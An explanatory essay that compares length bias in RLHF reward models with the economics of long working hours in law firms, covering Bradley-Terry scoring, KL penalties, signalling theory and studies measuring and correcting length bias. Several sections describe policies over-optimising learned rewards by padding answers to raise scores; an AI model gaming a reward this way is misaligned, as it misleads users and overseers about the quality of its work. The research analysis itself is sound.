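# Length bias in reward models and the economics of long working hours

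## How reward models score answers, and why working hours are a useful comparison

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for better answers. Companies that build chat assistants use these scores to train the language models that write the answers. A reward model has a length bias if an answer's length changes its score even when the quality stays the same. The more familiar bias is towards long answers, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that training against such scores often makes a language model's answers longer. Some recent reward models have the opposite bias.

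Labour economists have studied a problem that looks much like length bias. A law firm cannot easily tell what a junior lawyer is worth, but it can count the hours the lawyer bills. If it promotes people based on their hours, they work too many hours. Economists have a theory of why this happens and what might help. Whether that theory applies to reward models depends a good deal on where the models' scores come from.

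### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four gives six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these pairs. In the last step, it trained the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly, using only those scores and no further human judgments.

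Developers ask people to compare answers because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Developers use these preferences mainly where they have no correct answer to check against. The law firm has a similar problem, because the value of its work is also hard to measure directly.

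The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of answer A is $e^{r_A}$, where $r_A$ is its score, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Lambert stresses in *Lecture 2* that only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the winners that people chose as probable as possible. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, strongly when the model had the order wrong and barely at all when it already had the right order by a wide margin.

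Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Now suppose the reward model also adds half a point to A because A is longer.

| A's lead on quality | A's chance of winning on quality alone | A's chance with a 0.5 bonus for length |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% |

The half-point bonus gives an answer a 62% chance of winning what would otherwise be a tie. It brings a slightly worse answer level with the other one and makes little difference to a clear winner. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers were equally far apart, and each labeller chose independently according to the formula, that rate would imply a typical gap of about 1.6 points. This rough calculation rests on a made-up assumption, but it suggests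 that the bonus would be nearly a third of the usual gap between two answers.

Developers know that a learned score is imperfect, and the standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

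where the coefficient β sets the price of straying. To estimate the divergence, developers sample answers from the policy and compare how probable each one is under the policy and under the starting model. The penalty discourages the repetitive or garbled text that can earn a high score from a reward model that has never seen anything like it.

The penalty does much less against a bias towards length. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives the policy that this objective would produce if training ran to its optimum. The probability of each answer is its probability under the starting model multiplied by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the longer one gets the half-point bonus, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β at 0.5. With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used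 in their main experiments, the ratio is around 270,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum. Still, a bonus that has only a small effect on a single comparison can strongly influence what the policy writes, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether the move is an improvement.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations still included such a penalty in 2026. Many developers leave it out when they train on verifiable rewards, which come from checking a result against a known answer or a software test. Lambert explains that these checks are much harder to over-optimise than a learned score.

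Over-optimisation here means that the policy gets better at earning a high score while the score becomes a poorer measure of what users want. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy can still score well on new prompts if the same reward model scores its answers.

### What a comparison leaves out

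In one of Lambert's teaching examples, an annotator chooses between two answers about France's capital. One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the longer answer, perhaps because the date is useful, the fuller sentence seems more polite, or there is simply more of it. The dataset records which answer won but not why.

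A reward model is fitted to many thousands of such pairs. If the winners tend to be longer than the losers, a model that adds a little for length will predict the labels better than one that does not, and the fitting procedure optimizes only for prediction. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that a feature that plays no part in people's preferences can gain weight like this. The winners may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with qualities that people do care about. For example, if careful answers also tend to be long, some of the weight that should go to care goes to length. Both effects come from the mix of comparisons in the data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix the problem.

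Their mathematics concerns direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself and skips the separate reward model. They also assume that a score is a weighted sum of features. Neural reward models are more complicated, but *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same thing in one trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a dataset of preference pairs. The model learned surface cues that do predict the chosen answer in that data, so in a narrow sense it made no mistake. The trouble starts when training pushes a policy to produce those cues for their own sake. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features and noisy preferences both made a learned reward more likely to depend on the wrong features. Optimising such a reward moved the policy away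 from the data the reward was learned from, towards behaviour with high learned reward and low true reward.

Some reward models write out their reasons before they give a verdict, which makes it possible to see a right answer reached for a wrong reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the written reasons of several such models with those of human annotators. Among the correct verdicts, some 20 to 30% came with flawed reasons, even from strong models. In one of their examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model chose the first for its structure and its "comprehensive approach". The human annotator also chose the first, because the second contained historical errors. Training that checks only the verdict would reinforce the model's reason just as firmly as the human's. (A language model did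 the comparing in this study, so the percentages are approximate.)

### Hours in a law firm

The study of working hours closest to this problem is *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996). Partners in a large law firm share its income, so each gains when the firm promotes people who are inclined to work very hard. Firms can't observe that inclination directly, so they use billable hours in deciding whom to promote. The economists argue that this creates a rat race, an equilibrium in which junior lawyers work inefficiently long hours because firms use those hours to identify the lawyers inclined to work hard. Data from two large firms supported the argument.

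Hours seem to matter less once a firm has a better measure of its workers. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports a survey of more than 1,700 partners in which higher pay was associated mainly with bringing in work and charging higher rates. Billable hours alone had no statistically significant link to pay. This evidence should be treated with caution, since partners have already succeeded in the earlier competition over hours. But it is consistent with employers counting hours because they lack a better measure.

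The comparison is clearer if we separate an input, an output and an evaluator's estimate of the output, which people often conflate when they talk about hard work. A lawyer's hours are an input. The output is what the work is worth to the firm and its clients, and the estimate is what the partners believe it is worth when they decide on a promotion. For a language model, the output is how correct and useful an answer is, and the estimate is the reward model's score.

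Treating length as an input is slightly awkward, because a longer answer takes more computation to write, but its length is also part of what the reader receives and has to read through. The billable hour is somewhat similar, since a firm that charges by the hour both uses hours and sells them. The term "visible effort" covers both cases. It means the features of work that an evaluator can see without judging its quality: hours for a lawyer, and length, lists and displayed steps for an answer.

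The reward model's estimate is also two steps removed from the output, because the model predicts the choices of labellers who are themselves estimating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes their labels as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A preference for length can enter at either stage. If labellers pick longer answers that are no better, a reward model that copies them perfectly will have a length bias, and fitting their choices more closely will not remove it. The bias can also come from the fitting, if the labellers judged well but the model credited length for something else's effect.

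### Rat race, incentive problem or statistical error

Is length bias, then, a rat race, some other incentive problem, or a statistical error in which nobody is behaving strategically at all?

A rat race requires three demanding conditions. First, answers must differ in quality in ways the evaluator cannot see. Second, adding a paragraph must be easier for a good policy than for a poor one, which economists call the single-crossing condition. Third, the evaluator must be right, on average, to take length as a sign of quality. In a law firm's rat race, the employer judges correctly, because the lawyers with the longest hours really are the ones most inclined to work hard. The waste is in the extra hours they work to show it. A reward model that scores long answers higher than they deserve does not meet the third condition.

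Incentives can also distort work when no worker is secretly better than another. *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of production workers on piece rates, who may turn out more goods of a lower standard if volume is easy to measure and quality is not. The equivalent for a language model would require that its behaviour follow the score, that the score reward length more than length is worth, and that writing more reduce something readers value, such as accuracy or brevity. A related possibility, signal jamming, requires an evaluator who expects people to work to raise the estimate of their ability and who corrects for it. People still do this work because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are.

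For length bias to arise as a statistical error, longer answers need only win more often in the training data, and the fitting procedure need only fail to distinguish correlation from causation. Unlike the incentive explanations, this one predicts that the bias should appear even when a reward model scores a fixed set of answers written without knowledge of the model, and that it should weaken or reverse when the training data changes. Reward models that penalise length fit this explanation better than they fit a rat race, although a developer who overcorrected for an earlier bias could produce the same result.

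More than one of these can be true at once. A statistical error could create the bonus for length, and training a policy against the score would then turn it into an incentive problem. The policy need not intend anything, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely and the economic argument about piece rates requires only that behaviour follow the reward. The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Better comparison data could repair a statistical error but would do little about a rat race, where the evaluator's inference is already correct.

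## The rat race: how hours come to stand for ability

The theory of the rat race starts from a simpler question: how can job applicants show an employer abilities that it cannot see?

### Signals and what they cost

Employers often take months to find out what a new worker can do because the job takes time to learn, and the contract may fix the worker's pay in the meantime. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, therefore compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer has to set a wage based on what it can observe about the applicant. Applicants can't control some of these characteristics, such as age. Spence uses the word "signal" only for those they can change at a cost, and education is his main example.

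If employers pay applicants according to how productive earlier workers with the same education turned out to be, applicants will decide how much education to get by weighing the higher wage against the money, time and effort it takes. They only have to respond to wages, much as a policy in training responds to its scores, and need not think of themselves as sending a signal.

Employers can use education to tell applicants apart only if it costs less for those who are more productive. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wages in the same way and get the same amount of education. The usual form of this requirement, the single-crossing condition, is that each additional unit of education costs less for more productive workers. The name comes from a graph of wages against education, on which each curve joins the combinations that one type of worker likes equally well.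 Under this condition, a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once.

In Spence's example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker half as much. Education does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. Less able workers stay below the threshold if it is above 1, and more able workers reach it if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer finds that the workers it pays 2 are worth 2.

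Spence calls beliefs like this employer's self-confirming. The beliefs determine the wages, the wages determine how much education people get, and the employer then sees how productive its new workers are. The employer would revise its beliefs if they proved wrong, but in equilibrium what it sees matches them.

The outcome can still be wasteful, because a threshold of 1.9 sorts people no better than a threshold of 1.1 but costs the more able workers nearly twice as much. Spence shows that if employers judge men and women separately, men could face a threshold of 1.1 and women one of 1.9, even if the two groups have the same abilities and costs.

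Everyone can lose from signalling. If half the workers are more able and nobody gets any education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, less able workers get 1, and more able workers get 2 minus an education cost of more than 0.5, which leaves them with less than 1.5. Nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. More able workers can gain from signalling only if they are a minority, because the average wage without it would then be below 1.5.

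Spence also found equilibria in which people pay for a signal that carries no information. Suppose that half the workers are more able, as before, and that the employer expects anyone with a certain amount of education to be average and anyone without it to be less able. If that amount costs a less able worker under 0.5, everyone gets it. The employer then can't tell more able workers from less able ones, but anyone without the education would earn 0.5 less. This can happen even when education costs everyone the same. Something similar could happen with length if every policy wrote long answers because short ones scored badly, and length carried no information about quality.

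Spence concedes that sorting people into the right jobs has value, so the waste from signalling depends on what other ways there are to sort them.

### The speed of a production line

Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, applied similar reasoning to working conditions. In Spence's model, workers get their education and employers then interpret it, whereas in Akerlof's, firms set the conditions and workers reveal something about themselves by the job they take. Stiglitz (1987), in *The Causes and Consequences of The Dependence of Quality on Price*, groups this with other choices that reveal information about people, such as how much insurance they buy.

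It is puzzling that overwork persists when firms compete for workers. Rebitzer and Taylor (2010), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives*, note that lawyers, consultants and assistant professors commonly complain that their hours are too long and interfere with raising a family. A firm that offered these people the hours they wanted ought to attract the best of them.

Akerlof describes a production line whose workers share a reward for their total output. Some are more inclined to work hard than others, but the firm can't tell them apart and pays them the same wage. The hard workers would earn more if firms could recognise them. The firm therefore runs the line faster than even the hard workers would like. The others find that speed still more unpleasant and go elsewhere. The hard workers accept the discomfort because they no longer share their pay with people who do less.

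A firm that slowed its line alone would attract low-effort workers from all the other firms. Rebitzer and Taylor point out that all firms would be more profitable if they slowed down together. They add that overwork can persist even when there are very few low-effort workers to keep out.

### An example with two types of worker

In a model with two types of worker, firms can see how many hours each person works but not that person's type. A worker who puts in *h* hours is worth *h* + *v* to a firm, where *v* is 1 for the high type and 0 for the low type. The fatigue and lost leisure from those hours are equivalent to losing *h*²/2 in pay for the low type, but only *h*²/4 for the high type. At any number of hours, the added burden of working slightly longer is therefore half as large for the high type, which satisfies the single-crossing condition. Because firms compete for workers, they pay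 each worker what they believe that worker is worth.

If firms could see the types, people would work until another hour cost them as much as it produced. That is 1 hour for the low type and 2 for the high type. After subtracting the cost of effort from their pay, they would be left with

$$\text{low type: } 1 - \frac{1^2}{2} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{high type: } (2+1) - \frac{2^2}{4} = 2$$

Now suppose that firms can't see the types and assume that anyone who works 2 hours is a high type. A low type who works 2 hours gets paid 3 at a cost of 2, and the net gain of 1 is twice what honesty would bring. All the low types would do this, and firms would be paying 3 for workers worth 2. To set themselves apart, the high types have to work long enough that imitation stops being worthwhile:

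$$h + 1 - \frac{h^2}{2} \le 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h \ge 1+\sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$$

At 2.41 hours the high type nets 1.957 instead of 2. A high type who went back to 2 hours would look like a low type and net only 1, so none do. The firms' inference is now correct, since everyone who works 2.41 hours is a high type. The last 0.41 hours are wasteful because what they produce is worth less than the effort they take.

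High types work about 20% longer than they should and lose only 2% of their net gain. But the loss grows quickly as the hidden difference between the types becomes more valuable.

| Value of *v* for the high type | Hours needed to deter low types | Hours the high type works | Loss to the high type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
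| 4 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0.84 |

When the hidden difference is worth 0.5 or less, there is no waste. High types work 2 hours because it suits them, and low types don't find it worth copying them, so hours still distinguish the two types. Long hours among able people are therefore weak evidence of a rat race, since they might have chosen those hours anyway.

The shortest requirement that separates the types is 2.41 hours, but a longer one could also sustain itself. If firms believed that only people who worked 3.5 hours were high types, the high types would work 3.5 hours, confirming the belief. The same is true of any requirement up to 4 hours. Competition should bring the requirement down, because a firm that asked for 3 hours could hire the high types away without attracting any low types.

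Competition also stops the requirement from falling below 2.41 hours, even when low types are rare. Suppose only one worker in a hundred is a low type, and all firms agree to ask for 2 hours and pay everyone the average value, 2.99. High types would net 1.99 and low types 0.99, so everyone would be better off than in the rat race. But one firm could then ask for 2.1 hours and pay 3.095. High types would gain slightly by moving there, low types would lose, and the firm would make a small profit on each person it hired. The firms that kept to the agreement would soon have mostly low types, whom they would be overpaying. An enforceable cap of 2 hours would prevent this, although in this example high types would gain from it only if low types made up less than about 4% of workers.

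### Why partners care how associates feel about work

Landers and colleagues studied Akerlof's idea in law firms, where they could ask people about it. New lawyers at a large firm start as salaried associates. After several years, the firm either makes them partners, who own the firm, or requires them to leave.

As Rebitzer and Taylor describe the model, all lawyers are equally productive, but some prefer longer hours than others. The hidden trait is thus a taste for work rather than skill. This taste matters because partners divide the profits equally. In a firm of 100 partners, one who brings in another $1,000 keeps $10 of it, so every partner is tempted to let the others do the work. Partners who don't much mind long hours will do this less, and an associate's willingness to work such hours for years is a credible sign that they don't much mind them.

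Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, describe another incentive in the model. Retiring partners sell their shares to the next generation, and can sell them to more productive lawyers if the firm has hired people who find effort less burdensome. Firms offer different combinations of hours and salary, and lawyers who find effort equally burdensome choose the same combination and end up working together. As a result, associates work more than the efficient number of hours to show which type they are, and partners work fewer than the efficient number because they share what they earn.

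In the model's equilibrium, as Barlevy and Neal note, every associate becomes a partner and nobody leaves, which is not what happens in real law firms. The model offers a reason for the long hours, but it doesn't explain why firms dismiss so many of the people who work them.

### What lawyers at two firms reported

Landers and colleagues asked lawyers at two large firms on the East Coast of the United States what counts in promotion decisions and whether associates would like to work different hours. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Rat Race*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, that partners ranked the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second. About a third of partners considered hours a very important indicator of quality. Associates also thought that hours indicated quality, and considered hours the most important factor in promotion.

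Associates therefore seem to have given hours more weight than partners said they did. The associates may have misjudged the partners, or partners may rely on hours more than they admit. Bleakley offers a reason they might. No partner knows every associate's work well, and groups within a firm campaign for their favourites. When partners can't agree on whose work is better, they look for something objective, and hours are easy to count.

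Bleakley also separates two inferences that partners might draw from long hours. Someone who has worked them is obviously willing to do so, but it is much less clear that this person does better work. The rat-race model requires only the inference about willingness. A similar inference would be of little use in a reward model, because users want correct, useful answers and have no reason to care how willing a language model is to write at length.

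Rebitzer and Taylor report that most associates would have preferred to work less for correspondingly lower pay, but that their willingness to do so depended heavily on how long other associates worked. This makes sense if partners compare associates, because someone who cuts back alone looks less committed, whereas a cut for everyone leaves the comparison unchanged. If associates simply disliked their hours, their colleagues' hours shouldn't matter much.

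A later and larger survey found a similar wish for shorter hours. Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007) reported an online poll by the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association. Of 2,377 self-described associates, 84.2% said they would accept less money in exchange for a lower billable-hours requirement. The most popular cut in hours was 20%, which 31.9% of them chose, and most respondents would have taken an equal cut in pay.

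This poll is weaker evidence for a rat race than its size suggests. Anyone could answer it, and unhappy associates had more reason to. It also measured only whether people wanted shorter hours, without the question about colleagues that made the earlier survey informative. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, a Los Angeles lawyer whose firm required 2,000 billable hours a year and paid a starting salary of $145,000 said that lowering the requirement for every associate wouldn't work. In this lawyer's experience, most of the people the firm recruited wanted top pay and highly engaging work. A firm would be reluctant to cut its hours alone whether it was in a rat race or its recruits really preferred the money.

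Direct tests of the theory were rare for a long time. *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (2006) looked for rat-race effects by comparing professionals in larger and smaller cities. Its authors knew of only one earlier paper with evidence of such effects, the law-firm study. Young lawyers averaged 50.3 hours a week in the larger cities and 48.3 in the smaller ones, while middle-aged male lawyers worked similar hours in both. This would make sense if young lawyers are still proving themselves and face more rivals in a big city. However, big cities also have different firms and clients, which may give more of the urgent work to junior staff.

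### Other reasons for long hours

The survey of two firms can't rule out several other explanations. One is that long hours are worth more in some jobs. Barlevy and Neal cite work by the economist Claudia Goldin, who argues that the returns to long hours can be great where people have to communicate constantly with clients and colleagues, as in law firms. If that is right, the last few hours of the week are not wasted. It could also explain part of the survey's most telling result, since a lawyer who has to work closely with colleagues has good reason to keep the same hours.

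People may also learn more by working long hours early in their careers. Rebitzer and Taylor describe a study by Dora Gicheva of people who had taken the entrance test for business school. Longer hours when young went with faster wage growth later, but only among those who worked at least 48 hours a week. Employers may have been rewarding long hours as a sign of ability, but if the people who worked more also learned more, they would deserve the raises.

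Barlevy and Neal explain long hours as a useful audition for lawyers who don't yet know whether they would make good partners. Signal jamming also assumes that workers have no private knowledge of their ability. The rat race, by contrast, assumes that workers know something about themselves that the firm does not.

In *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, the legal scholars Kovvali and Masur (2025) attribute overwork partly to broader causes: employers' power in the labour market, laws that favour full-time jobs, and people's tendency to overestimate how happy more money will make them. They point out that new lawyers who want to practise elite corporate law generally have to accept long hours at a large firm or give up that career. They also observe that when one person works longer, colleagues have to follow to stay competitive for promotion. A shortage of senior positions is enough to create that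 pressure, even if everyone were equally inclined to work hard and the firm knew it.

Landers and colleagues confined their model to promotion within a firm, but associates may also be working to impress other employers. Rebitzer and Taylor suggest that six years at a firm known for gruelling hours can show other employers a trait that is otherwise hard to observe. *The Rat Race Revisited* (van Boxtel, 2023) extends Akerlof's model to industries such as consulting and investment banking, where people often change firms. In this version, the contract a worker accepts reveals the worker's type. This strengthens the incentive to take a demanding job, because the job can impress later employers as well as the current one.

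All of these accounts predict long hours, and several predict that people will watch their colleagues. The rat race account differs from the others in its combination of assumptions, and the two-type example shows what each assumption contributes.

### The conditions for a rat race

| Condition | In the example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers differ in a way the evaluator can't see | Firms see *h* but not *v* | Low types work 1 hour and high types 2, with no waste |
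| The signal costs the better type less at the margin | Working slightly longer costs the high type half as much | Hours that deter low types deter high types too, so hours can't separate them |
| The evaluator infers correctly | Everyone who works 2.41 hours is a high type | Firms overpay imitators until experience corrects them |
| Looking like the better type brings a large enough prize | Passing for a high type adds 1 to pay | At 0.5 or less, low types don't imitate and high types work 2 hours |
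| Some of the hours are wasted | The last 0.41 hours cost more than they produce | Hours reveal the type, but nobody works too long |

Strictly speaking, the waste is a consequence of the other conditions, but it is on the list because it needs a separate check. A firm can have hidden types, differing costs and a correct inference without anyone working too long, as in the example when the prize is small.

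The law-firm evidence supports some of these conditions better than others. Partnership is clearly a prize, since associates who fail to become partners lose their jobs. Associates' wish for a shared reduction in hours suggests that some of those hours are wasteful, but doesn't show how many. The survey also supports the idea that partners treat hours as a sign of motivation. It is harder to tell from survey answers whether partners are right to do so. That would require a record of how hard lawyers worked after promotion.

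Partners have a strong reason to promote the right people, because they share their profits with those they promote. If associates who worked long hours regularly became lazy partners, the existing partners would lose money and could learn from it. Spence's self-confirming beliefs depend on this kind of feedback. An evaluator that never learned how its choices turned out could keep rewarding long hours whether or not they predicted later performance.

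## How strongly reward models favour length

A preference for length can appear in the comparisons used to train a reward model, in its scores, and in the answers of a policy trained on those scores. Measuring one reveals little about the other two. Singhal and colleagues measured all three in 2023. Their models are old now, but the experiments show how a slight preference in the data can lead to much longer answers.

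### Three datasets from 2023

In the first dataset, WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The second, Stack, contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. For the third, RLCD, a language model wrote pairs of replies in a conversation, one with instructions to be helpful and the other with instructions to be unhelpful. The reply written to be helpful counts as the winner, with no human judgment. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a small language model, Llama-7B. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

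| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: how often the longer answer wins | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Reward model: correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy: average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Policy: share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't arise because some questions need longer answers than others.

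The preference for length is weakest in WebGPT's data but strongest in its reward model, so an imbalance in the data can't be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently each reward model ranked its training pairs. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, which suggests that the model learned little from them. When a model was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, and this was equally true when it was wrong. The WebGPT reward model matched people's choices only 61.5% of the time, about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. Reward models seem to rely more on length when quality is hard to learn, much as Bleakley's law partners turn to hours when they can't agree on whose work is better.

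To find how much of the policy's improvement came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, which gives the 2% in the table. This figure is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few of the new ones were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare. In another run, a stronger KL penalty kept the answers shorter and the within-group share of the gain rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. The share on Stack may be higher because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

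Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A simulated judge built from OpenAI models compared each trained policy with the model it started from. On WebGPT, the judge preferred the policy trained on the formula 56% of the time and the one trained on the learned reward 58% of the time. On each of the other two datasets, the formula did one percentage point better than the learned reward.

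Length alone does not seem to explain the judge's preferences. The formula's answers on WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from the learned reward. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers averaged 141 tokens, but the judge preferred them only 48% of the time. The formula also did worse without the KL penalty. The researchers suspect that the penalty ruled out repetitive text, which pushed the policy to fill the extra space with description. The result reflects worse on the learned reward than on the judge, because a reward model fitted to thousands of human comparisons produced a policy hardly better than one trained to hit a length target.

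### Attempts to hold length down

Each of three changes to training cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. One tripled the KL penalty, another rescaled the scores, and the third kept very long answers out of the training updates. The judge preferred the resulting policies to the ordinary one 45%, 49% and 48% of the time, and only the 45% was a statistically significant loss. Removing around 100 tokens therefore made little difference to the judge, which suggests that much of the added text was padding. All three policies still wrote more than the 100 tokens they had started from.

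Directly subtracting points for length was less successful. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to converge, and the policy's reward never rose. That makes sense if length was most of what the policy could learn from the score, since the penalty would cancel it. On RLCD, training worked and cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judge preferred the result to the ordinary policy only 44% of the time.

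The researchers also tried balancing the data by discarding comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and score, but it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, lower than always choosing the longer answer would achieve. Some loss was to be expected because length helps predict people's choices, and the smaller dataset may have contributed. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the judge preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

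A different change to the data avoided the loss of accuracy. The researchers added pairs in which a losing answer to the right question is preferred to a winning answer to a different question. These pairs teach the reward model about relevance and don't directly target length, but adding them halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and weakened it on the other two datasets. The policies' answers shrank to 139 tokens on WebGPT, with no clear loss in quality according to the judge, but grew to 112 tokens on RLCD.

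### Newer reward models that penalise length

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers from their training data, and some seem to have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They had a language model attempt each problem many times and kept one correct and one wrong solution. The same model then wrote a much longer version of the correct solution. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the longer versions 477.

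A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
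| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length. It scored 84% on verbose answers, but the correct answer was always the longer one in that test, so the score does not show mathematical ability. The four newer models could judge the mathematics but gave verbose answers lower scores. The Allen Institute's model preferred the wrong answer 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when it was verbose.

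Readers may reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, so scoring it lower is not in itself a bias, but the penalty was sometimes large enough to outweigh correctness. If the rewriting introduced mistakes, some of the drop was deserved. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the drop, since correcting only how the reward models treat verbosity recovered much of the lost accuracy.

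### Removing the length direction

Inside a reward model, an answer becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point $h$ in a space with many dimensions. Fein and colleagues took the average point for verbose correct answers and subtracted the average point for concise ones. This gives a direction, $p$, along which answers move as they become wordier. With $p$ scaled to length one, the correction removes whatever part of the answer's position lies along it:

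$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The same correction can remove a bias for or against wordy answers. In many reward models the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, written $w \cdot h$, so the correction changes the score by $-(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. If $w \cdot p$ is positive, the reward model has been favouring wordy answers, and the correction lowers their scores. If it is negative, the correction raises them.

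Suppose each unit along the direction $p$ lowers an answer's score by half a point, and that a concise answer lies one unit along it and a verbose answer four. The verbose answer would then score 1.5 points lower and, by the Bradley-Terry formula, have an 18% chance of winning a comparison that should be a tie. After the correction, position along $p$ no longer lowers either answer's score.

In the mathematics test, the correction reduced the gap between concise and verbose answers from 25 points to 6 for the Allen Institute model, and from 14 to 3 for the larger Skywork Qwen model. It had little effect on Skywork Llama 8B, whose gap was already small. The correction lowered the five models' average accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, on RewardBench 2, a public test of whether reward models rank better answers higher.

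The benefit was also modest when Fein and colleagues used the reward models to choose answers, which is closer to how developers use them. They generated 64 solutions to each of 807 mathematics questions and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-N. The correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the four newer models, length and score were almost uncorrelated among the 64 solutions even before the correction. Their penalty may matter mainly for answers as long as the 477-word rewrites, which a language model would seldom write unprompted.

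### When the same model leans both ways

The newer models don't penalise length in every test. Fein and colleagues repeated the best-of-64 test with open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for general assistants. The three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13, while the Allen Institute's model gave them slightly lower scores. On RewardBench 2, length and score correlated positively for all five models. Some of that correlation may reflect quality, because the benchmark mixes different prompts and its longer answers may be better.

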